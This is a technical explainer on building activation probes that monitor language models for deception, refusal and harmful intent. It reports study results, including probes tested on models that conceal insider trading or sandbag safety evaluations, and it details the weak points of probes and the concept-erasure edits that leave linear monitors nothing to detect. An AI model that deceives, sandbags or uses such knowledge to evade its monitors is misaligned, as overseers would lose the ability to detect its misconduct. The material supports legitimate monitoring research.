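# Choosing the dimensionality of activation monitors for deception, refusal and harmful intent

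## What an activation monitor is and what its dimensionality means

An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numerical state to score some property of the text, such as whether the model is deceiving its user, refusing a request or helping with something harmful. The language model computes this state anyway as it processes text, so the monitor adds only a little arithmetic, whereas checking the model with a second language model can double the cost of a service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for cyber-attack requests performed about as well as classifiers built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

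The builder of a monitor must decide how much of the model's internal state it can use. That state contains thousands of numbers per word, while labelled examples of deception often number in the hundreds. Researchers describe this as a choice of dimensionality, but they use the word for at least four different quantities, and good advice about one can be wrong for another.

### From activations to a score

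A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector of d numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta used in many probing experiments, d is 4,096.

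A response of fifty tokens yields fifty activations at each layer, but the monitor has to return one score. Pooling is the rule that reduces many values to one. Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation. This can serve as a summary because the model computes it from all the tokens before it (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Mean pooling takes the average. Max pooling keeps the largest values, which brings out a signal present in only a few tokens but makes the score sensitive to outliers. Attention pooling learns from the training data how much weight each token should get.

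A linear monitor scores an activation x by

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) and b is a constant. The monitor flags the text when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Since b and τ do no more than shift the cut-off, the substance of the monitor lies in w: a direction in activation space, along which it measures how far each activation extends. Mean pooling leaves this picture intact, because the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation.

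There are two common ways to find w. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. Logistic regression instead treats 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))) as the probability that x is a positive example, and picks the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + λ‖w‖²,

with yᵢ = +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The sum penalises wrong and hesitant scores on the training data. The last term penalises large weights, more heavily as λ grows.

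### The strategic-deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the monitor that much later work copies. Their main training set consists of pairs in which the model's response is the same true statement, but one instruction tells the model to be honest and the other tells it to be deceptive. They drop the last five tokens of the response, so that it ends before it is clear whether the statement is true or false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that because the words are identical, any difference between the two activations must come from the instruction, so the classifier has to pick up intent instead of content. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives the full settings for a reconstruction: 306 pairs, activations from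 layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each dimension rescaled by its mean and spread in the training data, and logistic regression with λ = 10.

The tests were much harder than the training data. In the tests, the same model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms in safety evaluations (sandbagging), or plays a character with an incentive to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means the monitor tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

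AUROC is useful for comparing monitor designs because it needs no threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) varied only the pooling of a difference-of-means monitor and found an average AUROC over 20 domains of 0.952 with the last token, 0.932 with the mean of the response, 0.885 with the maximum and 0.853 with the mean of all tokens. But the last token gave the worst results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which studied high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is scattered across the text.

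A monitor in service needs a threshold, and an operator can tolerate only so many false alarms. The other common measure is therefore the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of positive examples the monitor flags when τ is set so that it flags, say, 1% of negative examples. On a service with a million harmless responses a day, 1% still means 10,000 false alarms. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which no operator would choose, so it can be high even when the monitor performs poorly at the threshold in use. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

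At that rate the deception probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. That range probably does not cover every test set, since the reconstruction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* caught 86.7% on the role-playing scenarios, which that paper reports as agreeing with the original. The choice of negatives is a more important caveat, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, which the probe scores much lower than honest answers in the test scenarios. The probe may also partly detect text about deception, according to *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary from Apollo Research, the group behind the original paper. It also fires on honest confessions of earlier deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judge the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

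Smaller models gave worse results with much the same method. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reached an AUROC of 1.000 with Llama-3.1-8B on held-out statements similar to the training data, but at best 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios. On Gemma-2-9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an average of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with 0.374 on one of them.

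### Principal components

Builders who want to give the classifier fewer than d numbers usually use principal components. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use on the hidden states of language networks back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1991. To reduce activations to k dimensions, builders make the first k components the columns of a d × k matrix P and replace each activation x with the k numbers Pᵀx.

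In the six models studied in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026), 30 principal components account for 40–90% of the variance in activations that have roughly 5,000 dimensions. Monitors often perform almost as well when only a few dozen components are kept, at least on data like their training data. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), keeping 64 components changed the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by less than one percentage point. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each property varied by at most five points as k went from 4 to 64. But the reduction can remove information a monitor needs, because principal components are calculated without labels, and a direction with little variance may be the one that separates deceptive from honest responses.

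Linear monitors are appealing partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. The inner product of an activation with that direction would then measure the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many features that fit this description and several that do not, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

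### Four quantities under one name

| Quantity | What it counts | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension k | The numbers per activation that reach the classifier | The builder, who decides which components or other directions to keep |
| Rank r | The independent directions in the d × c coefficient matrix of a linear monitor with c outputs | The labels, which set an upper limit, and any tighter limit that the builder imposes |
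| Number of factors | The separate inner products that a nonlinear monitor computes and then combines into one score | The architecture of the monitor |
| Concept dimension | The directions that the language model uses to represent the property | The language model; researchers estimate it with a stated test |

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares deception monitors whose different kinds of dimensionality are easy to confuse. One monitor classifies activations by projecting them onto two directions, intended to represent truth and whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Its "2D" is an input dimension, k = 2. Another adds a quadratic term xᵀWx to the linear score and may restrict W to low rank. That rank counts factors and is unrelated to the r of a monitor with several outputs, although both are matrix ranks. The attention probes of Kramár and colleagues have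 ten heads by default, each with its own weight vectors, so they also combine many inner products into a score for a single label.

Builders can also enlarge d itself. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) distinguishes a probe's capacity (its number of parameters) from its input span (the layers and tokens that supply its activations). The paper's larger probes take activations from six layers at once.

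Unlike the other dimensions, concept dimension describes the language model rather than a setting of the monitor. If a model represents deception along five directions, a monitor with one direction may still separate the classes well, as long as deceptive responses score higher on some weighted sum of the five. Conversely, a property represented along a single direction can require a large k if activations vary little along that direction, because it then comes late among the principal components.

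### Why one label gives one direction

Take any d × k matrix P, reduce the activation to z = Pᵀx, and fit a linear score with weights v on the k numbers in z. Then

v·z + b = vᵀPᵀx + b = (Pv)·x + b.

Pv is a vector of d numbers, so the monitor is an ordinary linear monitor with w = Pv. It measures activations along one direction, whatever the value of k.

For example, let d = 3, let P keep the first two coordinates, and let the fit return v = (2, −1). Then w = (2, −1, 0). The activations (1, 2, 5) and (2, 4, −3) differ in both coordinates that P keeps, yet both score b. The classifier reduces two dimensions to one number, and no later step can recover the other dimension from that number.

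Most of these studies rescale the activations first, which does not change the conclusion. Dividing each coordinate by its spread multiplies x by a diagonal matrix, which can be absorbed into w by the same algebra, and subtracting the mean only changes b.

With one binary label, k determines which directions the fit can reach, because the vector w must be a combination of the columns of P. At k = 1, w can only be a multiple of the first component, so the labels determine only its sign and length. At k = d, w can point in any direction. Going from 10 components to 100 gives the fit a larger set of possible directions, but the monitor still uses only one. To monitor more than one direction, a builder needs either more label columns, which raise the upper limit on r, or a nonlinear step between the activation and the score.

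With a linear classifier, the two-dimensional probe of Moustafa and colleagues amounts to logistic regression with its direction restricted to a chosen plane. Its average AUROC over their four test sets and two layers was 0.48, against 0.47 for unrestricted logistic regression. Both averages are below chance, so comparing them gives little guidance on which plane to choose.

### Too few dimensions and too many

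If k is too small, P may discard some or all of the direction that separates the classes, and no amount of training data will recover it. If k is too large, the monitor can fit directions that separate the classes only on the training set.

Part of that danger is fitting noise. The deception probe's 306 pairs make 612 responses. Bajwa and Poesio counted a median of six scored tokens per response in their version, which comes to about 3,700 activations, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of their model. When there are fewer examples than dimensions and the examples are linearly independent, some direction separates the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

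The other part is incidental features, which are differences that correlate with the label in the training set, such as the wording of its prompts, but with something else in other data. Testing on held-out examples from the same source does not reveal them. Bajwa and Poesio's probe scored 1.000 on unseen statements, which is good evidence that it had not merely fitted noise, but that score did not predict the 0.706.

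Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how much a smaller input can help with this. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. With all 4,096 dimensions, the AUROC was 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then searched the first 100 principal components, adding one at a time as long as the AUROC on the new data improved. The search stopped at about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging, with gains of 0.22 and 0.23. These gains are an upper bound, because the search chose components using labelled examples from the new data, which a builder facing an unknown shift would not have. The same number of components taken in order of variance did far worse on both tests. All these probes scored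 along one direction and learned their weights from the same role-playing examples. They differed only in which directions were available for fitting, and the choice of components mattered more than their number.

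## How the labels limit the number of directions

A linear monitor trained on one binary label scores activations along one direction, however many input dimensions it receives. Whoever writes the labels therefore sets the maximum number of directions, usually before anyone collects activations.

### Counting directions from the label columns

With c label columns, a linear monitor returns c scores,

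s(x) = Bᵀx + b,

where B is the d × c coefficient matrix and b holds c constants. The rank of a matrix cannot exceed its number of columns, so r is at most c.

Mutually exclusive classes allow one direction fewer than they have columns. Suppose every response belongs to exactly one of K classes, and each class has a column with 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. Every row then adds up to 1, so the last column follows from the others and adds nothing. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) shows the same limit geometrically. It finds the directions along which the class means lie far apart relative to the spread within classes. Two means lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so K means give at most K−1 directions. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₀, the direction is

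w = Σ_w⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ_w is the covariance within the classes. The inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, proved that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, this one direction contains all the information about the class. A nonlinear monitor could then do no better.

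When labels can occur together, c separate yes-or-no labels allow c directions, because no label's column has to be determined by the others. A builder could instead treat every combination of labels as a class. Three labels have eight combinations, which would allow seven directions, but each combination would need its own examples.

These are upper limits. Two labels that always occur together in the training data have identical columns and count as one. If the builder has already labelled mutually exclusive types of deception, an extra "deceptive" column adds no direction, because it is the sum of the columns for those types.

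The K−1 limit does not always reduce accuracy. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used short biographies labelled with 28 professions and activations from BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions. A classifier identified the profession correctly in 76.0% of cases using the subspace found by LDA, which has at most 27 dimensions, compared with 74.7% using all 768 dimensions. A classifier using the same subspace also identified the person's gender correctly in 73.4% of cases, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Directions fitted to one set of labels can also encode other properties that correlate with those labels.

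### Splitting "deceptive or not"

Deception covers several acts, such as concealing a relevant fact, exaggerating a result or stating something false, and annotators could mark each act in its own column. Separate columns can improve a monitor without adding a direction. Suppose that on one axis of activation space honest responses average 0, concealments +2 and exaggerations −2, each with a variance of 1. If the two acts are equally common, deceptive responses also average 0, so the axis doesn't help a linear monitor trained on the pooled label. With a column for each act, the concealment score rises along the axis and the exaggeration score falls, and flagging a response when either score is high catches both acts. The two scores are exact opposites, so B still has rank 1.

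Whether real models arrange kinds of deception like this is an empirical question, but something similar occurred in one of the datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used. Deceptive responses in that dataset tended to score below honest ones on a direction fitted to other deception.

Splitting a label into narrower ones makes each estimated direction less precise. If σ² is the variance of an activation dimension, the estimated difference between two class means has an error variance of σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) in that dimension, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 300 deceptive and 300 honest responses, this is σ²/150. Splitting the deceptive responses evenly among three acts leaves 100 examples of each, which doubles the error variance to σ²/75. An act that accounts for a tenth of the deceptive responses has only 30 examples, and its error variance is 5.5 times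 the original.

To restore the original precision for all three acts, the builder needs 300 examples of each, or 900 deceptive responses if no response shows two acts. The rarest act determines how large a random sample has to be. If one deceptive response in ten exaggerates, the sample needs about 3,000 deceptive responses to yield 300 exaggerations. Annotators also have to make three judgements about each response instead of one. When the labels share directions, fitting them jointly can recover some of the lost precision.

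### When no linear monitor can beat a constant

The axis on which honest and deceptive responses have the same average is a case of a general theorem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- All classes have the same mean activation.
- Every activation dimension has zero covariance with every label column.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function. The logistic loss and the squared error are both convex.

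The first two conditions are equivalent because the covariance between dimension i and the column for class j equals the share of examples in class j, multiplied by the difference between the class's mean and the overall mean in that dimension. Equal means imply the third condition by Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, a linear monitor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class, which is also its score for the class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, the monitor can therefore do no better than one that gives every example the same score. Conversely, if a constant is the best prediction under the logistic loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at w = 0, so the class means are equal.

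For a binary label, all the covariance between activations and label lies along Δ = μ₁ − μ₀. An edit that removes one dimension can therefore bring it to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does this with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For one binary label its formula reduces to

x′ = x − Δ · [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ],

where Σ is the covariance of all activations and μ their mean. The vector Σ⁻¹Δ points the same way as LDA's w, so the first bracket is the LDA score up to scale. LEACE measures each activation along w and then subtracts a multiple of Δ, which is usually a different direction. On the data used for fitting, the class means then coincide exactly, and a second linear monitor fitted to the same label and data has nothing left to find.

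The theorem does not cover accuracy at a threshold, because the share of correct decisions is not a convex loss. If the groups in the invented example are normally distributed, the axis has an AUROC of 0.5, and logistic regression on the pooled label gives it a weight of zero given enough data. Yet a threshold on that axis with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 19% of deceptive responses, nearly all of them concealments. The usual fitting methods will miss the axis because its covariance with the label is zero, even though it could be of some use.

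### Why iterative nullspace projection reports more directions

An older erasure method seems to contradict the count of one direction per binary label. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on the label and take its weight vector w.
2. Remove the component of every activation along w, replacing x with x − (x·u)u, where u is w scaled to length 1.
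3. Train a new classifier on the result and remove its weight vector as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The number of rounds may not equal the number of directions that represent the property. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions.

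The extra rounds occur because w is generally not parallel to Δ. Take two dimensions with Δ = (1, 1), within-class variances of 1 and 4, and no correlation. LDA gives w proportional to (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves a mean difference of about (−0.18, 0.71), which is 51% as long as the original. By the theorem, a second classifier can still beat a constant, so the procedure finds two directions even though the means differ along a single line. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, some of the mean difference can remain after each of many rounds.

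Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, tested this on the same word embeddings by removing Δ itself. One projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, while the iterative method needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With neutral words as a third class, two projections reduced it to 34.2%, and 12 iterative rounds reduced it to 34.9%. One and two projections are the K−1 limits for two and three classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to the iterative method's classifier, a support vector machine, whose weight vector depends mainly on the examples at the edges of the classes, whereas the means depend on all of them. Removing Δ works less well when a few outliers pull a mean away from the bulk of its class, because a classifier may then stay fairly accurate after the means coincide.

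Late rounds may also fit noise, because a classifier can still fit chance differences in its training sample after the real difference between the means is gone. An experiment by Haghighatkhah and colleagues supports the view that late rounds have little to do with the label. Over 35 rounds, the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, mostly between rounds 8 and 14, when classifiers could barely detect gender. One projection along Δ followed by 34 along random directions produced nearly the same correlation, averaging 0.478 over 500 runs.

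The gap between the two counts is wider with more classes. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues ran the iterative method for 20 rounds, which removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. The number of rounds therefore depends on the classifier and the sample as well as the language model, and the same is true of counts of deception directions obtained this way.

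### Directions that class means miss

Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways. In statistics, the search for a few directions that keep all the information about a label is called sufficient dimension reduction. Sliced inverse regression, a standard method, first whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1. It then groups the examples into slices by label value, averages each slice, and keeps the directions along which the averages differ. A binary label gives two slices, so the method can find only one direction.

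Chen and colleagues extend this limit to methods that compare covariances, but there it does not hold. Sliced average variance estimation computes the covariance matrix Vⱼ of the whitened activations in each class j and takes the leading eigenvectors of

M = Σⱼ pⱼ(I − Vⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the share of examples in class j, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the classes. Two covariance matrices can differ along any number of directions, so M can have a rank well above 1 even for a binary label.

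On the invented axis, the honest responses have a variance of 1. The deceptive responses have a variance of 5 because the two deceptive acts sit at +2 and −2. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, the overall variance is 3. Whitening turns the class variances into 1/3 and 5/3, so M is 4/9 on this axis, compared with 0 on any axis where the classes do not differ. The covariance-based method therefore finds the axis that sliced inverse regression misses. *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (2019) describes the method's general advantage as recovering information that the slice averages miss because of symmetry.

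Sliced average variance estimation needs more data because it estimates covariances. A mean has d entries, but a covariance matrix has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) reports that the method does worse than sliced inverse regression when examples are few, because it has to estimate a covariance within each slice. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) reports that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when labels take a finite number of values, but that result concerns large samples. With 306 examples per class, as in the strategic-deception training set, each estimated covariance matrix has a rank of at most 305. A builder would first have to reduce the activations to k dimensions, and even at k = 50, each class's covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries to estimate.

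Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much such directions add in modern language models. They erased sycophancy, gender and response safety from middle-layer activations of 13 models, using 7,200 training examples for each of the 39 combinations of model and concept. After LEACE, a small neural network trained on the edited activations still beat the majority guess by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then took the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices and removed its two eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The network's advantage fell to 8.9 points, averaged over the 38 combinations where the edit lowered accuracy on a related control task by at most three points. Removing a third eigenvector did not reduce the advantage further and began to harm accuracy on the control tasks.

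The network's advantage after these steps varied widely around the average. It was 0.3 points for sycophancy, 11.5 for safety and 14.8 for gender. Avitan and colleagues removed most of that advantage for gender and safety only by adjusting each activation separately, guided by a nonlinear classifier. One mean direction and two covariance directions therefore did not hold all the information about safety. A nonlinear monitor would not necessarily beat a linear one by 11.5 points, because this figure measures what a network can recover after the edit. On intact activations, much of that information may duplicate what the linear score already provides.

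A monitor needs a nonlinear step, such as squaring the projection, to use a direction on which the classes differ only in variance. The labels then no longer fix the number of directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes learning a projection that makes the entire distributions of the classes match, and the user has to choose its rank. The paper finds no rank that is best in general, because removing more directions erases more information about the label but also more of the other information.

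### Testing a subspace for retention and leakage

A direction that supports an accurate monitor may hold only part of what the model represents about a property. Naowarat and colleagues therefore test separately whether a subspace is enough to classify the property and whether information about the property remains outside it. Retention is the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the activations' components inside the subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of one trained on what remains after removing the subspace. They estimate the subspace on one set of examples, train the classifiers on a second and test them on a third.

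The tests for gender in the biographies used BERT as released and versions fine-tuned to predict professions. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Classifiers with access to all dimensions reached 99.1% on the original model and 96.1% on the fine-tuned ones. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% on both.

| Method | Retention, original | Leakage, original | Retention, fine-tuned | Leakage, fine-tuned |
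|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 92.7 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 94.1 |
| Difference of means | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 67.8 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 95.9 | 68.5 |

On the original model, all four methods find a single dimension that predicts gender almost perfectly. But removing the logistic-regression direction hardly affects a newly trained classifier, while removing the LEACE direction leaves it only five points above guessing. More than one subspace can therefore retain most of the information about a label, so a builder who finds an accurate direction for deception can't conclude that it is the only one.

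LDA and LEACE have the same retention because both measure activations along w, as the formula for LEACE shows. Their leakage differs because LDA removes w and LEACE removes Δ. The best direction to remove can be a poor one for a monitor to use. In the fine-tuned models, removing the difference of means erases gender about as well as LEACE does, but the difference of means predicts gender correctly in only 72.9% of cases, against 95.9% for LDA.

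Both LEACE leakage figures are above 53.5%, by 5 points on the original model and 15 on the fine-tuned ones, because LEACE's guarantee covers only the examples used for fitting. The means of new examples differ slightly from those in the fitting set, and a classifier can use that difference.

A subspace fitted to one set of classes can miss much of the information that distinguishes new ones. In HuBERT, a speech model with 768 dimensions, Naowarat and colleagues fitted a LEACE subspace to 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. With the subspace removed, a classifier could still identify the new speakers with 54.4% accuracy (leakage), where guessing gives 2.7%. The subspace alone gave 48.9% accuracy (retention), against 79.9% with all dimensions. When they fitted the subspace to 1,172 speakers, leakage was still 39.7% with 40 dimensions. It fell to 6.9% with 500, but the subspace then also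 held much of the information about which sounds were being spoken. If kinds of deception behave like speakers in this respect, the number of directions that suffices for the labelled kinds will be too small for kinds missing from the training data.

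## Fitting several labels together by reduced-rank regression and canonical correlation

With separate labels for concealment, exaggeration and false statements, a linear monitor can use three directions, but it then has fewer examples from which to estimate each one. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) fits all the labels at once and makes them share directions. It is least-squares regression with the rank of the coefficient matrix limited to r, where r is usually smaller than the number of labels. *Optimal Selection of Reduced Rank Estimators of High-Dimensional Matrices* (Bunea, She and Wegkamp, 2010) traces the study of such estimators to Anderson (1951) and their name to Izenman (1975).

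### The model and the algorithm

The model is

Y = XA + E, with rank(A) ≤ r.

Each of the n rows of X is an activation of d numbers, and the matching row of Y holds that example's c labels. The model is Y = XA + E, where A is the unknown d × c matrix of true coefficients and E holds the errors. The monitor's matrix B estimates A. If A has rank r, it factors into UVᵀ, where U is d × r and V is c × r. A monitor whose B has this form computes the r inner products Uᵀx and scores each label as a weighted sum of them. With d = 4,096 and five labels, an unrestricted B has 20,480 free coefficients, while a B of rank 1 has 4,100.

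Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, give the fitting procedure, which has a closed form:

1. Centre the data by subtracting its mean from every column of X and Y. Without this step the means count as variance and can raise the rank by one.
2. Compute the least-squares coefficients B_LS = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and the fitted labels Ŷ = XB_LS.
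3. Take the singular value decomposition of Ŷ. It writes Ŷ as a sum of rank-1 terms σⱼqⱼvⱼᵀ, largest σⱼ first. Each vⱼ is a weighted combination of the labels, and σⱼ² is proportional to the predicted variance along it.
4. Keep the first r combinations as the columns of a c × r matrix V.
5. Recover the activation directions as the columns of U = B_LS V. The monitor's coefficients are B = UVᵀ.

Step 2 on its own gains nothing from having several labels, because it gives the same coefficients as c separate regressions. The sharing comes from steps 3 and 4. They give the best possible fit of rank r because the squared error splits into two parts,

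‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖².

The first part does not depend on B. The second is smallest when XB is the rank-r matrix closest to Ŷ, which the truncated decomposition gives. Bunea and colleagues show that the extra error equals the sum of σⱼ² over the dropped terms.

Wu and Pillow explain that truncating the decomposition of B_LS instead of Ŷ gives the same answer only if activations vary equally in all directions. A large coefficient on a dimension that hardly varies has little effect on the predictions, so coefficient size is a poor measure of a dimension's importance.

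Reduced-rank regression can be fitted to labels for deception or refusal even though most of them are 0 or 1, because it minimises the mean squared error on the training data whatever the distribution of the errors. A builder who prefers a logistic loss can put the same limit on the rank of a generalised linear model, but that model has to be fitted iteratively. *Robust Reduced Rank Regression* (2015) mentions this extension.

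A more serious obstacle is that XᵀX has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activation dimensions. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (2026) proves that different formulas for the solution still agree when a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse, but this does not make the estimate accurate. Ridge RRR shrinks the coefficients by replacing XᵀX with XᵀX + λI in step 2, then continues in the same way.

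### A worked example with two labels

Take two activation dimensions that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and two labels, also scaled to variance 1. Suppose there is enough data for the least-squares fit to recover the true coefficients:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Activation dimension 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The activations predict 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance of label 1 and 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 of the variance of label 2, or 0.56 in total. The fitted labels have the covariance matrix AᵀA, with rows (0.36, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.20). Its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of A, are about 0.533 and 0.027. One shared direction therefore accounts for 0.533/0.56, or 95%, of the explained variance.

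The leading label combination is v = (0.81, 0.58), and the activation direction is Av = (0.72, 0.12). Scaled to length 1, this direction is (0.99, 0.16), which is close to dimension 1. At rank 1, the predictable share of label 1's variance falls from 0.36 to 0.351, a relative loss of under 3%, and that of label 2 falls from 0.20 to 0.182, a relative loss of 9%. The weight of label 2 on dimension 2 falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and label 1 gains a weight of 0.09 on dimension 2, although it does not depend on that dimension.

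These percentages understate what can go wrong. At rank 1 the two scores are multiples of each other, so they put all responses in the same order, and no threshold can separate responses with only label 1 from responses with only label 2. This matters a great deal if concealment and exaggeration go to different reviewers, but hardly at all if the operator wants one alarm for any kind of deception.

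In return, the shared direction is less noisy. Av is 0.81 times the coefficients of label 1 plus 0.58 times those of label 2, so errors in the two estimates partly cancel. If three equally common acts shift activations in the same way, the average of their mean differences is the pooled mean difference, so averaging reverses the doubling of error variance caused by splitting the label.

A builder could get this precision from one pooled label, but when concealments and exaggerations shift activations in opposite directions along an axis, pooling them cancels the shifts and loses the axis. Reduced-rank regression with a separate label column for each act finds the combination (1, −1) of the two columns, up to scale, and keeps the axis at rank 1.

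### Weighting the labels: canonical correlation analysis

Reduced-rank regression ranks directions by how much label variance they predict, which puts rare labels at a disadvantage. A 0/1 label that applies to a share p of responses has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the label applies to half of them and 0.0196 if it applies to 2%.

Suppose a common label applies to 50% of examples and a rare one to 2%, so their variances are 0.25 and 0.0196. One activation direction predicts 20% of the common label's variance and another predicts 80% of the rare label's, with no overlap between labels or directions. The first direction adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the explained variance, and the second adds 0.8 × 0.0196 = 0.016. At rank 1, reduced-rank regression therefore keeps only the first direction, even though the second predicts its label much better. This could easily happen with a monitor for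 harmful requests, since the worst requests tend to be the rarest.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the disadvantage by ranking directions by correlation. The method is Harold Hotelling's, from 1935 and 1936. It looks for a direction u in the activations and a combination v of the labels that maximise

corr(Xu, Yv) = uᵀΣ_XY v / √(uᵀΣ_X u · vᵀΣ_Y v),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the activations and the labels, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between the two. Each further pair maximises the same quantity while staying uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, describe how to find all the pairs at once. Whiten both sides and decompose the cross-covariance that results:

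C = Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2).

The singular values of C are the canonical correlations. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Σ_X^(−1/2) gives the activation directions.

CCA is a weighted form of RRR. Weighted RRR minimises the trace of (Y − XB)Γ(Y − XB)ᵀ, in which Γ sets how much errors on each label count. With Γ = Σ_Y⁻¹, this is ordinary RRR on the whitened labels YΣ_Y^(−1/2). Their fitted values are

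XΣ_X^(−1/2) · C.

The columns of the first factor are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so multiplying by it leaves the right singular vectors of C unchanged and scales all its singular values equally. Steps 3 to 5 of the RRR algorithm then return the canonical directions. Donnat and Tuzhilina (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions*, prove this and trace the connection to Izenman's paper. They study data that, like a monitor's, has many columns on one side and few on the other. They warn that plain CCA fails when the columns outnumber the examples, and that a pseudo-inverse may not fix this.

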